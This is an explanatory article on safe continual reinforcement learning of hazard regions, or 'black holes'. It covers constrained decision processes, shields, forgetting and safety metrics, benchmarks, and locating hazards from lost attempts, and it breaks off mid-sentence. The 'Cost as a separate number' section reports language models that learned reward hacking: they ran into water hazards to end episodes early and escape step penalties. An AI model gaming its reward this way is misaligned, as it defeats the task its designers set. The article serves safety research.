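# Continual learning of hazard regions ("black holes") in reinforcement learning

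## Hazard regions, black holes and learning that does not stop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the world stays the same, but continual reinforcement learning does not. The continual learning of hazard regions belongs to both fields, because an agent that works for a long time encounters dangers nobody marked beforehand and has to learn to avoid each new one without forgetting the older ones.

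*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a Mars rover as its motivating example. The rover trains in conditions that only approximate those on Mars. Once there, it meets unfamiliar terrain and weather, its parts wear out, and damage could end the mission. Coursey and colleagues identify only a handful of earlier studies that address safety and continual learning together.

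### A grid with two hazards

Much of the research uses gridworlds, which Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare to a chessboard in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent occupies one cell and can move to any of the four adjacent ones. Leike and colleagues defend these simple environments as minimal checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in one is unlikely to behave well in a harder one.

In a grid of five columns and five rows, an agent starts at (1,1) and its goal is (5,5), where cells are written as (column, row) and counted from the bottom left. During training, the agent learns to avoid a hazard at (3,3). After training, a new hazard appears at (2,4), and nobody tells the agent. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used a grid of the same size with one lava cell, and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering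 the lava as an unacceptable one. As in this example, obstacles appear after training in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they occupy cells on the agent's best path.

The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, which here is its cell. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and the transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On this grid, every transition probability is 0 or 1. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. With the values used by Leike and colleagues, the agent receives +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the agent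 reaches the goal, hits a hazard or runs out of time.

The quickest routes to the goal take eight moves and score 42. There are 70 of them, of which 36 cross (3,3) and another 16 cross (2,4). Suppose training settles on one of those 16, which goes up the first column to (1,4), right along the fourth row to (5,4), then up. This route works well until (2,4) becomes dangerous, after which the fourth move destroys the agent.

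Many agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they keep learning from. Leike and colleagues trained one agent, Rainbow, for a million steps with a buffer that held the latest 10,000 transitions, so late in training it was learning from the most recent one per cent of its experience. Once an agent has become good at avoiding (3,3), its buffer soon holds no record of the agent ever having entered it. When (2,4) becomes dangerous, the buffer is still full of safe crossings of that cell.

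### Where the name comes from

A *hazard region* is a set of states or state-action pairs that the agent must avoid. A *black hole* is a special case in which the agent loses all reward and all step-by-step data from any attempt that enters the region, though it still learns that the attempt was lost. The term entered reinforcement learning with an MIT thesis, Micali (2022), *Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Black Holes*. Statisticians call such data censored. Truncated data would also omit the number of missing attempts. If 100 attempts start and 88 return, an agent with censored data knows that 12 were lost, whereas with truncated data it has 88 records and no sign that there were more.

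Whether cell (2,4) is a black hole in this sense depends on what record remains after the agent is destroyed. If the last recorded transition is "right from (1,4), destroyed", the cell is an ordinary hazard with a known location. If the record shows only that the attempt was lost, any of the eight cells that the route enters could be responsible.

Distributed computing used the term earlier. *Black Hole Search with Finite Automata Scattered in a Synchronous Torus* (2011) defines a black hole as a network node that destroys every visiting software agent and leaves no trace, so at least one agent must be destroyed before the others can locate it. Work on the problem continues and now covers networks that change. *Don't Be Afraid to Die* (2026) deals with networks whose links can vanish, where an agent that fails to return may have met the black hole or may only be stuck behind a missing link.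 These searches use teams of agents, whose survivors can share information, while a lone learner has no survivors to rely on.

Other researchers use "black hole" loosely for any deadly cell. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022), an agent steers a spaceship across a ten-by-ten grid with four black holes. If it falls into one, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. The agent keeps the whole record, including the cell where it died, so no data is censored and the learning problem is an ordinary one.

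### Cost as a separate number

Giving hazards a low reward is not always enough to keep an agent out of them, because reward also serves other purposes, such as penalizing each step. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models on the environments of Leike and colleagues, including one where a robot must cross an island without touching the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently confused it with the goal, since both end the episode, and ending the episode early stops the penalty of 1 per step. The habit persisted in a model with 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, one training run escaped it, but other runs did not reliably do so. The same mistake can occur in the five-by-five grid, where walking straight into (3,3) takes four moves and scores −4, while wandering for 100 steps scores −100. An agent that cannot yet find the goal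 therefore scores better by entering the hazard quickly than by continuing to search.

The usual remedy is to count harm on a separate ledger. A *constrained Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards, a *cost* function C and a limit d. The value of a policy π from a state s is the reward it can expect to collect,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r(s_i,a_i)\right],$$

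where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Putting C in the place of r gives the expected cost, V with a superscript C. The agent's problem is then to make the expected reward as large as possible while the expected cost stays at or below d. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

If entering a hazard has a cost of 1 and ends the attempt, a limit of d = 0.05 allows the agent to die on one attempt in twenty, ignoring the discount. This is a *soft* constraint because it limits only the average cost, whereas a *hard* constraint allows no violation at all. Setting d to zero formally expresses a hard constraint, but an agent that has to estimate its costs from experience can still violate it while learning.

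A *shield* prevents bad moves more directly. It is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Leike and colleagues mention one version, a fail-safe policy that overrides the agent just before it would violate a constraint. On a grid, the shield can be a table of unsafe moves. Four entries protect (2,4): right from (1,4), left from (3,4), up from (2,3) and down from (2,5). The shield can block only what its *hazard map* marks as unsafe. The hazard map is whatever the agent uses to tell safe from unsafe, such as a table, a classifier, a statistical model or a text memory. Until someone or something adds those four entries, the shield does not stop the trained agent from entering the new hazard.

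### Four situations that look alike

An unexpected bad outcome looks the same to the agent whatever caused it, but how the agent should then treat its old records depends on what happened in the world. The literature often conflates four different cases.

A newly discovered hazard may have been there all along, in which case the agent's old data are accurate but incomplete. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a view in which all apparent change arises this way, because the world follows fixed rules and the agent sees only part of it. LavaGrid, a test environment from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), generates new lava for each episode using fixed probabilities. About 94% of episodes contain no lava, and only 1% of the lava that does appear is purple, the rarest type. An agent can therefore train for a long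 time before it first meets purple lava, even though the rule that produces it never changes.

A hazard may also be new. *Black Hole Search* (Kaur, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) defines an "eventually emerging black hole" as a node that may begin harmless but at some moment turns deadly and stays deadly. The running example has one at (2,4). The agent's old data are still correct elsewhere, but they wrongly show (2,4) as safe. They are also the best evidence of what happened. The agent's many safe crossings of (2,4) suggest that the hazard is new, whereas an agent that had never crossed it could not tell from one accident whether the hazard was new or had always been there.

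When a hazard moves or vanishes, some recorded warnings also become wrong and block good routes. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the safe bridge across a lava lake moves up or down by one cell after training. Their two agents did poorly in the environments that changed or endangered them in this way. The language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* did badly on the lava world before training but well after it, so this test is no longer very hard.

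In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that obstacles moving one cell per step under a fixed rule are not a distributional shift, but replacing that rule with random or two-cell moves is one. A patrolling hazard is therefore part of a stable environment as long as the agent's state includes the hazard's position. Even then, a map that lists only fixed cells becomes outdated at every step.

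Finally, the hazard can stay in place while the agent changes. Coursey and colleagues tested this by damaging a simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah, which loses or regains a leg every million steps while the speed limit stays at 3.2096 metres per second. On the grid, a worn wheel might sometimes carry the agent two cells instead of one. The action "up" at (3,1) used to lead to (3,2), but now it occasionally leads to (3,3). So (3,1) has become a *safety-critical state*, one in which at least one available action can lead into a hazard region at the next step. A hazard map that lists forbidden cells is still correct after the wear, but one that lists forbidden state-action pairs is now missing the pair of (3,1) and "up".

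The last three cases can all be changes in the transition probabilities, and they would then belong to the same category in the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues. Wibowo and colleagues do not explain how an agent could identify the source of a change from its own data.

### Constraints that outlive their task

A *task* is a period during which dynamics, rewards and hazards stay fixed. In the running example the first task has a hazard at (3,3), and the second has hazards at (3,3) and (2,4). Coursey and colleagues extend the constrained decision process to a sequence of tasks by letting the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and limits all depend on the task. During the current task τ, the agent looks for a policy that solves

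$$\max_\pi\; V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,$$

$$\text{and}\quad V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s) \;\le\; d_j^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau,\ \text{and every cost } j.$$

The first line is the ordinary aim of maximizing reward in the present task. The second line concerns memory. In any earlier task, the current policy may fall short of π*_κ, the best policy the agent had when it finished learning that task, by at most ε. The third line concerns safety. Each kind of cost must stay within its limit in the present task and in all earlier ones, under the dynamics and limits that applied at the time. All of this must hold from every state s.

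The grid shows why the definition includes a tolerance, ε. From the start, a route through (4,2) takes eight moves in both tasks and touches neither hazard, so the agent loses no reward by avoiding both. From (2,3), the best route in the first task goes up through (2,4) and takes five moves, but a policy that respects both hazards has to back out first and takes seven. That policy scores two points less on the old task, so ε must be at least 2, again ignoring the discount. The safety condition has no such tolerance and allows no excess cost.

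It also does not let an old hazard expire. If the danger at (2,4) later went away for good, the constraint from the second task would still apply, and a policy that sees only the agent's cell would have to keep avoiding (2,4). This makes sense for conditions that may return, the case Coursey and colleagues have in mind, but is poorly suited to a hazard that is permanently gone.

They also assume that changes are abrupt, that the agent knows when the task changes, and that the constraints are soft. In the running example, the change is abrupt, but the second assumption fails because the agent is not told about the new hazard.

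### Old knowledge against new

The memory line is there because neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier competence when a network trains on new data. If the agent kept its policy as a table, it could rewrite the entries around (2,4) and leave those around (3,3) alone. A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update that changes its behaviour at (1,4) can also change it at (3,2). Khetarpal and colleagues attribute the problem to training that optimises the agent's results on its current experience without accounting for past conditions that may return.

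Protecting the weights against change also makes it harder for the network to learn the new hazard. This conflict between retaining old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity) is called the *stability–plasticity dilemma*. In experiments by Coursey and colleagues, existing methods generally failed to keep costs low and prevent forgetting at the same time.

The dilemma arises quickly on the grid. After a few accidents at (2,4), the agent starts looking for another route. The obvious replacements are the 54 shortest routes that avoid (2,4), but 36 of them run through (3,3), the hazard that the agent learned about first and has had no recent reason to remember.

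Some forgetting may be tolerable for ordinary skills. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that a continual learner must stay good at everything it ever learned, and give the example of somebody who played tennis when young and never practised again. Forgetting a hazard is more serious than losing a few games of tennis, because an agent that has forgotten the hazard at (3,3) rediscovers it by entering that cell.

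## Setting the requirements and measuring success

How much one such rediscovery matters depends on the application, so designers have to settle several requirements before choosing a learning method. Much of the literature takes these requirements for granted. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most existing safe reinforcement learning methods assume the safety constraints are known in advance.

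### How much harm is acceptable

Limiting expected cost to d, as a constrained decision process does, is only one way to state a safety requirement. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, writes out another, which limits the chance of a violation at each step:

$$\Pr_\pi(c_t > \tau_t) \le \delta_t \text{ for every } t.$$

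Here c_t is the cost at step t, τ_t is the cost above which a step counts as a violation, and δ_t is the highest probability of a violation that the designer accepts. On the grid, where entering a hazard has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.001 per step allows at most 0.8% of eight-move attempts to end in a hazard. A hard constraint becomes a rule for individual actions, h_t(s,a) ≤ 0, where h_t is positive for every forbidden action.

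Tomashevskiy also treats d as a budget and converts it into a limit on each step: d minus the cost so far, divided by the number of steps left. For example, if a rover is allowed 10 units of wheel wear and has accumulated 4 with 60 steps left, it may add 0.1 units per step. This limit suits damage that builds up slowly, but it is little use against a fatal hazard, because the agent does not survive to take the remaining steps.

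A separate question is whether the agent can recover from a first mistake. Many learning methods try unfamiliar actions optimistically, which assumes that later gains can make up for early errors. Plaut (2025) objects in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. In each round of Plaut's model, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or commits and receives at most 1, with no limit on how much it can lose. Recovering from a loss of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 rounds, and because losses have no limit, no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

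If an operator can send another agent after the first one dies at (2,4), they lose one attempt and gain some information. A single rover can't learn from a fatal accident, so it needs a warning or a reason to stay away.

Designers also have to decide whether hazards are permanent. If they are, the agent never needs to delete a correct warning. Otherwise, it has to check whether old warnings still hold, which can be dangerous.

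### What the agent is told

Some agents receive a signal when the world changes. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation toolkit in which the experimenter chooses how much to tell the agent about a change. The agent can receive nothing, a flag that a parameter has changed, or the flag and the size of the change. Agents that plan ahead can also receive an up-to-date model of the environment. On the five-by-five grid, an agent that received only a flag would know to distrust its old data but wouldn't know which cell had become deadly.

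Keplinger and colleagues found that notification generally helped. When the mass of a pole kept changing in a balancing task, the planner Monte Carlo tree search averaged 702.7 with notification and 149.0 without. But notification did not help the same planner on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, where it averaged 0.15 with notification and 0.24 without.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) separates two signals that experiments often supply together. An agent uses task boundaries to decide when to consolidate what it has learned, and task identities to decide which behaviour to use. An agent given task identities could keep one policy per task and switch between them. Its results would then be little evidence of how well an agent performs when it has to notice task changes for itself.

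### Averages and worst cases

Suppose wheel wear gives the agent's eight-move route a 3% chance of ending in a hazard on the fourth move, while a ten-move detour is always safe. The short route scores 42 in 97 attempts out of 100 and −4 in the other three, an average of 40.62. The detour always scores 40, so an agent that maximizes average reward chooses the short route despite the risk.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) looks only at the worst outcomes. For a continuously distributed result X and a chosen fraction τ,

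$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X)\right],$$

where VaR_τ(X) is the value that X falls below with probability τ. With τ = 0.05, the calculation averages the worst five attempts in 100. For the short route these are three scores of −4 and two of 42, which average 14.4. The detour still scores 40 and now wins clearly.

Long lifetimes make averages even less informative. Meinert and colleagues note that one finite harm can disappear from a long-run average. A single loss of 1,000, averaged over a million steps, lowers the average by 0.001 per step. Discounting similarly shrinks distant harm. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 500 steps later counts for only 6.6 now, so an immediate gain of 7 outweighs it. For outcomes that are unacceptable whenever they happen, Meinert and colleagues prefer an explicit constraint to a large penalty.

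Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that replacing the average with a classical risk measure does not fully solve the problem. They consider two standard types, static and nested. A static measure assesses the risk of the outcome at one fixed time. If that time is finite, later events cannot affect the assessment. If it is infinite, the agent needs infinite memory to calculate the risk. A nested measure calculates the risk at each step from the risk at the next. This requires *time consistency*, meaning that if one outcome will look no riskier than another at the next step, it must look no riskier now. Rojas and Lee conclude that new observations could then never change which of two outcomes the agent considers riskier, so the agent could not adapt.

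Their argument against static risk measures is straightforward, but their argument against nested ones is weaker. Time consistency normally applies only when one outcome looks no riskier than another in every possible next situation, so the ranking can still depend on what the agent observes. The harder case is a change missing from the agent's model, such as (2,4) becoming deadly.

Rojas and Lee propose *ergodic* risk measures, which do not enforce time consistency and which the agent can calculate from a recent, finite stretch of experience. In a small test with two states whose reward distributions changed, an agent using CVaR in this way kept finding the better state. With hazard regions, however, an accident before the recent stretch no longer affects the assessment, so the agent needs another record of old hazards. The theory also assumes, among other conditions, that the agent can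 reach every state from every other within a task. A fatal hazard breaks that condition unless the agent restarts after each loss.

### Measuring what the agent remembers

The usual measure of forgetting compares the reward at the end of a task with the reward on returning to it. Coursey and colleagues average each over 20 episodes and divide the difference by the range that the agent learned:

$$F = \frac{r_{\text{end}} - r_{\text{return}}}{\left|r_{\text{end}} - r_{\text{start}}\right|}.$$

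An agent that starts at 100, reaches 1,600 and is at 1,300 when it comes back has forgotten 300 of the 1,500 it gained, so F = 0.2. A negative value means the agent performed better when it came back than when it left.

Normalized forgetting measures reward, so a low value does not show that the agent remembers hazards. In one robot benchmark from Coursey and colleagues, the method with the highest total cost had a normalized forgetting of only 0.006. They calculate total cost by adding up the costs during training on a task and dividing by the number of visits to that task, so it includes both accidents from first learning the task and accidents from forgetting it.

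A more direct companion to F is *cost on return*,

$$\Delta C = \bar{c}_{\text{return}} - \bar{c}_{\text{end}},$$

the average cost per episode just after the agent returns minus the average just before it left. If it had no accidents in its last 20 episodes and has three in its first 20 back, ΔC = 0.15. The first episodes matter because forgetting can be brief. Meinert and colleagues describe a *stability gap*, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply at the start of new training and then partly recovers. Tests at the end of each task miss it, but a fatal hazard needs only one bad episode.

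Cost on return still counts only the hazards that the agent happens to meet. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, therefore also check every safety-critical state, including those off the agent's usual route. If S_sc is the set of these states, the *critical-state safety rate* is

$$\Phi_{\text{sc}} = \frac{\text{number of states in } S_{\text{sc}} \text{ where the policy's preferred action is safe}}{\text{number of states in } S_{\text{sc}}}.$$

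The *trajectory safety rate* is the share of episodes without an unsafe action. Two hazards with no neighbouring cells in common have eight safety-critical states in total. A policy that acts unsafely in one of them has a critical-state rate of 0.875, but its trajectory safety rate can still be 1 if its usual route avoids that state.

Both patterns appear in the results of Anisimov and colleagues. After retraining without protection, agents in a game with poisoned apples scored 0.93 on critical states and 1.00 on trajectories. On Frozen Lake, the scores were 0.88 and 0.10, so a few badly placed wrong choices ruined most episodes. The trajectory rate measures the danger on the agent's current route, while the critical-state rate also covers routes the agent may need after the next change.

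These scores are accurate only if the agent always takes its preferred action. An agent that samples from its policy, as PPO does during training, could choose a fatal action 10% of the time in some state and still score 1 on critical states. So a test should also record the probability of each unsafe action.

### Measuring the hazard map

Where an agent keeps a separate hazard map, tests can compare its safe set with the truth:

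$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{certified states that are safe}}{\text{all certified states}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{certified states that are safe}}{\text{all safe states}}.$$

After (2,4) becomes deadly, 23 of the 25 cells are safe. An old map that excludes only (3,3) certifies 24 cells, so its precision is 23/24, or 0.96, and its recall is 1. Despite these high scores, the agent dies because the one wrongly certified cell, (2,4), is on its route. A very cautious map that certifies 15 cells, all safe, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.65. Low precision endangers the agent, while low recall forces it to take detours or cuts it off from the goal.

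The *repeated-mistake rate* is the share of accidents that happen in a hazard the agent has already entered. If an agent has ten accidents in four different hazards, six are repeats and the rate is 0.6. The total number of accidents should be reported with the rate, because an agent that keeps running into new hazards can have a low rate. With black holes, the experimenter has to count the repeats, since the agent may not know where it died.

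*Mapping delay* is the time from a hazard's appearance until the map marks it. If (2,4) becomes deadly at episode 1,000, first destroys the agent at episode 1,003 and enters the map at episode 1,012, the delay is 12 episodes, nine of them after the first loss. The number of losses during the delay matters more than its length, because a hazard that the agent never approaches can stay off the map without causing any losses.

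How much delay is acceptable also depends on how fast conditions change. Tomashevskiy divides the speed at which conditions change by the speed at which the agent can adapt, and treats a ratio above 1 as a warning. If a new hazard appears every 50 episodes and the agent needs 80 to map one, the ratio is 1.6 and unmapped hazards accumulate.

### A test schedule

These measures require a test in which old hazards go out of use for a while and then matter again. On the running grid, it could look like this:

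| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Hazard at (3,3), goal at (5,5) | Reward and cost at the start and end |
| Add a hazard and keep training | (2,4) becomes deadly without notice | Mapping delay, losses, repeated mistakes |
| Change the task | The goal moves to (5,1), both hazards stay | Critical-state safety at regular intervals |
| Return | The goal moves back to (5,5) | Forgetting and cost on return, from the first episode |
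| Probe | Learning is off, and a copy of the agent starts beside each hazard | Preferred action and probability of each unsafe move |

In the third stage, the best route runs along the bottom row, far enough from both hazards that the agent gets no practice at avoiding them. The agent should be able to see where the goal is. Otherwise, a poor score on return may only mean that it is still heading for the old goal, a problem that Meinert and colleagues distinguish from forgetting. The final probe is small because only eight moves, from six cells, lead into either hazard. Testing a copy of the agent in simulation keeps the probe from harming the original or teaching it anything.

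Experiments should run through the schedule at least once. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on sequences of 100 tasks and found failures that shorter sequences did not reveal. Researchers should also tune their methods on layouts not used for evaluation. Meinert and colleagues warn that tuning over a complete lifetime gives the agent information it could not have with only one life.

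### What zero failures can show

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If an agent has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. About 300 trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

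The trials also have to be independent. On a deterministic grid, a fixed policy that always starts from the same cell repeats the same episode, so 300 trials are no better than one. Direct probes are more useful here because they can cover every unsafe move.

Testing one trained agent over many episodes is also weak evidence of how reliably the training method produces safe agents, because each training run counts as only one trial. Coursey and colleagues trained each method five times. Even with no violations in five runs, the upper limit on the chance that the next run produces an unsafe agent would be 45%.

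### Available benchmarks

No public benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to add hidden hazards repeatedly during an agent's lifetime and then test the old ones. The closest match is *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a grid world that changes at an episode chosen by the experimenter. One of its original changes makes lava harmless, which tests whether an agent notices that a hazard has gone. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) also used the reverse change, LavaHurts, in which safe lava becomes lethal at a time unknown to the agent. NovGrid remains in use, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that its agents must experience a change to become aware of it.

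LavaHurts covers the second stage of the schedule but not the later ones. Balloch and colleagues distinguish their setting from continual learning because they evaluate agents only on the current world. Under that evaluation, an agent could forget every earlier hazard without lowering its score.

The newer benchmarks cover other parts of the problem. The grid worlds in NS-Gym change how often the agent slips, but not where the hazards are. Tomashevskiy varies traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise in a simulated motorway merge. Coursey and colleagues keep the safety rule the same throughout their three robot benchmarks. Anisimov and colleagues move the holes and poisoned apples between two tasks and check safety on the first afterward, but they give the method a list of unsafe actions, so the agent never has to discover a hazard.

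Meinert and colleagues reviewed 19 existing benchmarks and found that only two even partly tested how agents weigh outcomes against each other. Those two concern competing objectives and social dilemmas, not rare disasters.

Researchers who want to run the full schedule will probably have to build it. NovGrid is a reasonable starting point because it already lets them choose when the world changes and supply the new layout. They would need to add further changes, a return to earlier conditions, and the probes.

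## Locating a hazard from failed or lost attempts

An agent has to estimate where a black hole is before adding the hazard to its map, and its only evidence is that an attempt did not return.

### Learning when the record disappears

Micali's thesis deals with attempts of a fixed length. A black hole also erases the reward already collected, so the best action can depend on past rewards. Suppose a move offers 5 more points but has a 10% chance of ending in a black hole. An agent with 20 points should take the risk, because its expected total rises to 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. An agent in the same cell with 80 points should not, because its expected total falls to 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. A policy based only on the cell cannot distinguish these situations. Adding the points collected so far to the state solves this, but gives the agent many more states to learn about. Micali proposes three models of the problem,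 with different trade-offs between keeping the state space small and allowing a good policy without memory.

In two of the models, transitions and rewards do not depend on the past. For these, Micali gives a policy gradient algorithm, which uses sampled attempts to estimate which small change to the policy would raise the expected reward, then makes that change. Micali proves that after finitely many updates, the policy's expected reward is within a bounded amount of the best possible. The convergence rate is better for the more compact model.

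The proof requires every location to have some chance of being the starting point. A simulator can meet this condition by placing the agent anywhere, but a rover that always starts from its landing site cannot. Micali therefore also proves that converging to an optimal policy is feasible if the distribution of starting states is known. This result covers the five-by-five grid, where every attempt starts at (1,1).

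Knowing how often attempts start at each location helps locate the hazard. Suppose 100 attempts start, half from A and half from B, and 88 return, 50 from A and 38 from B. An agent that knows about the even split can infer that all 12 lost attempts started at B. Without that knowledge, 62 attempts could also have started at A, with 12 of those lost. Micali leaves open the case where the starting distribution is both unknown and sparse, meaning that attempts never start from some locations.

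Truncated data, where even the number of losses is missing, can be worse still. Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, give an example from 1897, when Galton analysed the speeds of American trotting horses. The register listed only horses that had trotted a mile in two and a half minutes or less, and nobody had counted the slower ones. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that if nobody knows which values are hidden, even infinitely many samples are not enough for a rough estimate of a normal distribution. (Daskalakis later supervised Micali's thesis.)

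An agent with censored data loses its advantage if it discards the lost attempts. Suppose a short route scores 42 but has a 10% chance of ending in a black hole, while a detour always scores 40. If lost attempts count as zero, the short route averages 37.8, so the detour is better. But if the agent averages only the attempts that return, the short route scores 42, so the agent keeps taking it. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) describes a similar "censoring trap" in demand estimation. A learner that mishandled censored observations drifted towards estimates that were too low, even when it also replayed old, uncensored data.

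Some theory puts a price on missing feedback. Guinet, Amin and Jaillet (2023), in *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among d actions and sees the result of action a with probability p_a. Their bound on the reward lost through imperfect choices is the ordinary one, with d replaced by an *effective dimension*:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{a=1}^{d} \frac{1}{p_a}.$$

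If the agent always sees the results of nine actions and sees those of the tenth one time in ten, the ten actions count as 19. The bound grows with the square root of this number, so it rises by about 38%. If a black hole destroys every record, the probability p_a of seeing a result is zero and the bound becomes infinite. But Guinet and colleagues assume that whether a result goes missing depends on the action, not on how good the result was. With a black hole, the disappearance is itself the bad result, and an agent that knows what it attempted can learn from it.

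### Finding the cell by elimination

Suppose that moves on the grid are deterministic and that the agent commits to a route before it leaves. Its operator then knows which cells it would have entered, even if no record comes back. After (2,4) becomes deadly, three attempts take place in this order:

- Lost: (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) (1,4) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4) (5,4) (5,5)
- Lost: (1,1) (2,1) (2,2) (2,3) (2,4) (2,5) (3,5) (4,5) (5,5)
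- Returned: (1,1) (2,1) (3,1) (4,1) (5,1) (5,2) (5,3) (5,4) (5,5)

If there is only one new hazard, it must lie on both lost routes, which share (1,1), (2,4) and (5,5). The third attempt passed safely through (1,1) and (5,5), so the hazard is at (2,4).

This works only because the third attempt took place after the hazard appeared. The agent had crossed (2,4) safely many times before that, and counting any of those crossings as evidence would clear (2,4) too, leaving no suspects. An empty list of suspects means that at least one assumption is false, in this case the assumption that the old records still apply. If there is one new hazard and it is permanent, any attempt that returns after the first loss can clear cells, but an attempt that returned shortly before the first loss may predate the hazard and so clears nothing.

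The assumption of a single new hazard matters just as much. If there are two, there could be one on each lost route. Leaving out (2,4) and the cleared cells, each route has five other suspects, so 25 different pairs of hazards would explain both losses with (2,4) perfectly safe. To see how much this weakens the inference, suppose each uncleared cell, apart from the known hazard at (3,3), has turned deadly independently with probability q. The chance that (2,4) is a hazard is then

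$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\left[1-(1-q)^5\right]^2}.$$

The second term in the denominator is the chance that (2,4) is safe and each lost route has at least one hazard among its other five suspects. The posterior probability that (2,4) is a hazard is 81% if q = 1%, but only 51% if q = 5%.

Engineers face the same problem when messages are lost in a computer network. Their approach, Boolean network tomography, uses the rule that a path fails if and only if at least one node on it fails. *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements* (Ma, He et al., 2015) shows that two possible sets of failed nodes can be told apart only if some path crosses exactly one of the sets. On the grid, both lost routes cross {(2,4)} and both also cross {(1,4), (2,5)}, so repeating these routes cannot show which set is deadly.

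Two more attempts can prove that (2,4) is deadly. On the first, the agent goes up the second column as far as (2,3), turns back and finishes along the bottom row and right column. If it returns, (2,2) and (2,3) are clear. On the next attempt, the agent goes one cell further, to (2,4), and vanishes. Since (2,4) was the only uncleared cell on that route, it must be deadly, however many other hazards there are. The proof requires losing a third agent and is valid only if nothing changed between the two attempts. Ma and colleagues similarly assume that failures persist during the tests.

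They also found that monitors locate failures much better when they can choose the paths, especially if a path may revisit nodes, as the there-and-back trip does. An agent that keeps following its preferred route lacks this control, so a thousand losses on the first route would narrow down the hazard's location no further than one loss.

A fixed set of routes can also distinguish only a limited number of hazard locations. Each route either returns or doesn't, so m routes have 2^m − 1 possible outcomes in which at least one is lost. The grid has 23 cells where a new hazard could be, excluding the start and the known hazard at (3,3), so telling them all apart takes at least five routes. *On Fundamental Bounds of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* (Bartolini, He and colleagues, 2019) derives upper bounds that also account for the network's layout and the routes' lengths.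 Finding the best set of routes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

Choosing each route after seeing the last result involves a tradeoff between the number of attempts and the number of agents lost. If exactly one of the first route's six remaining suspect cells is a new hazard, an agent can test them in order, going one cell further along the route each time and then retracing its steps. This takes up to five attempts but loses at most one more agent. Testing about half the remaining suspects at a time takes at most three attempts but can lose two agents.

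Elimination is less conclusive if the hazard does not always destroy the agent. If a cell destroys the agent on one visit in ten, a safe crossing is only slightly less likely than in a harmless cell. A single safe return therefore does not rule out a hazard on the route, and the agent has to lower the probability it assigns to one gradually.

### Learning which steps to blame

Large problems have too many states to eliminate by hand, so researchers train models on whole attempts labelled good or bad. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can learn efficiently from one label per attempt if the labels follow a parametric model, a formula with a limited set of unknown numbers.

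Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, use the labels to assign blame to individual steps. Their model estimates the probability that an attempt has not yet violated the safety constraint, and writes this as a product with one factor per step:

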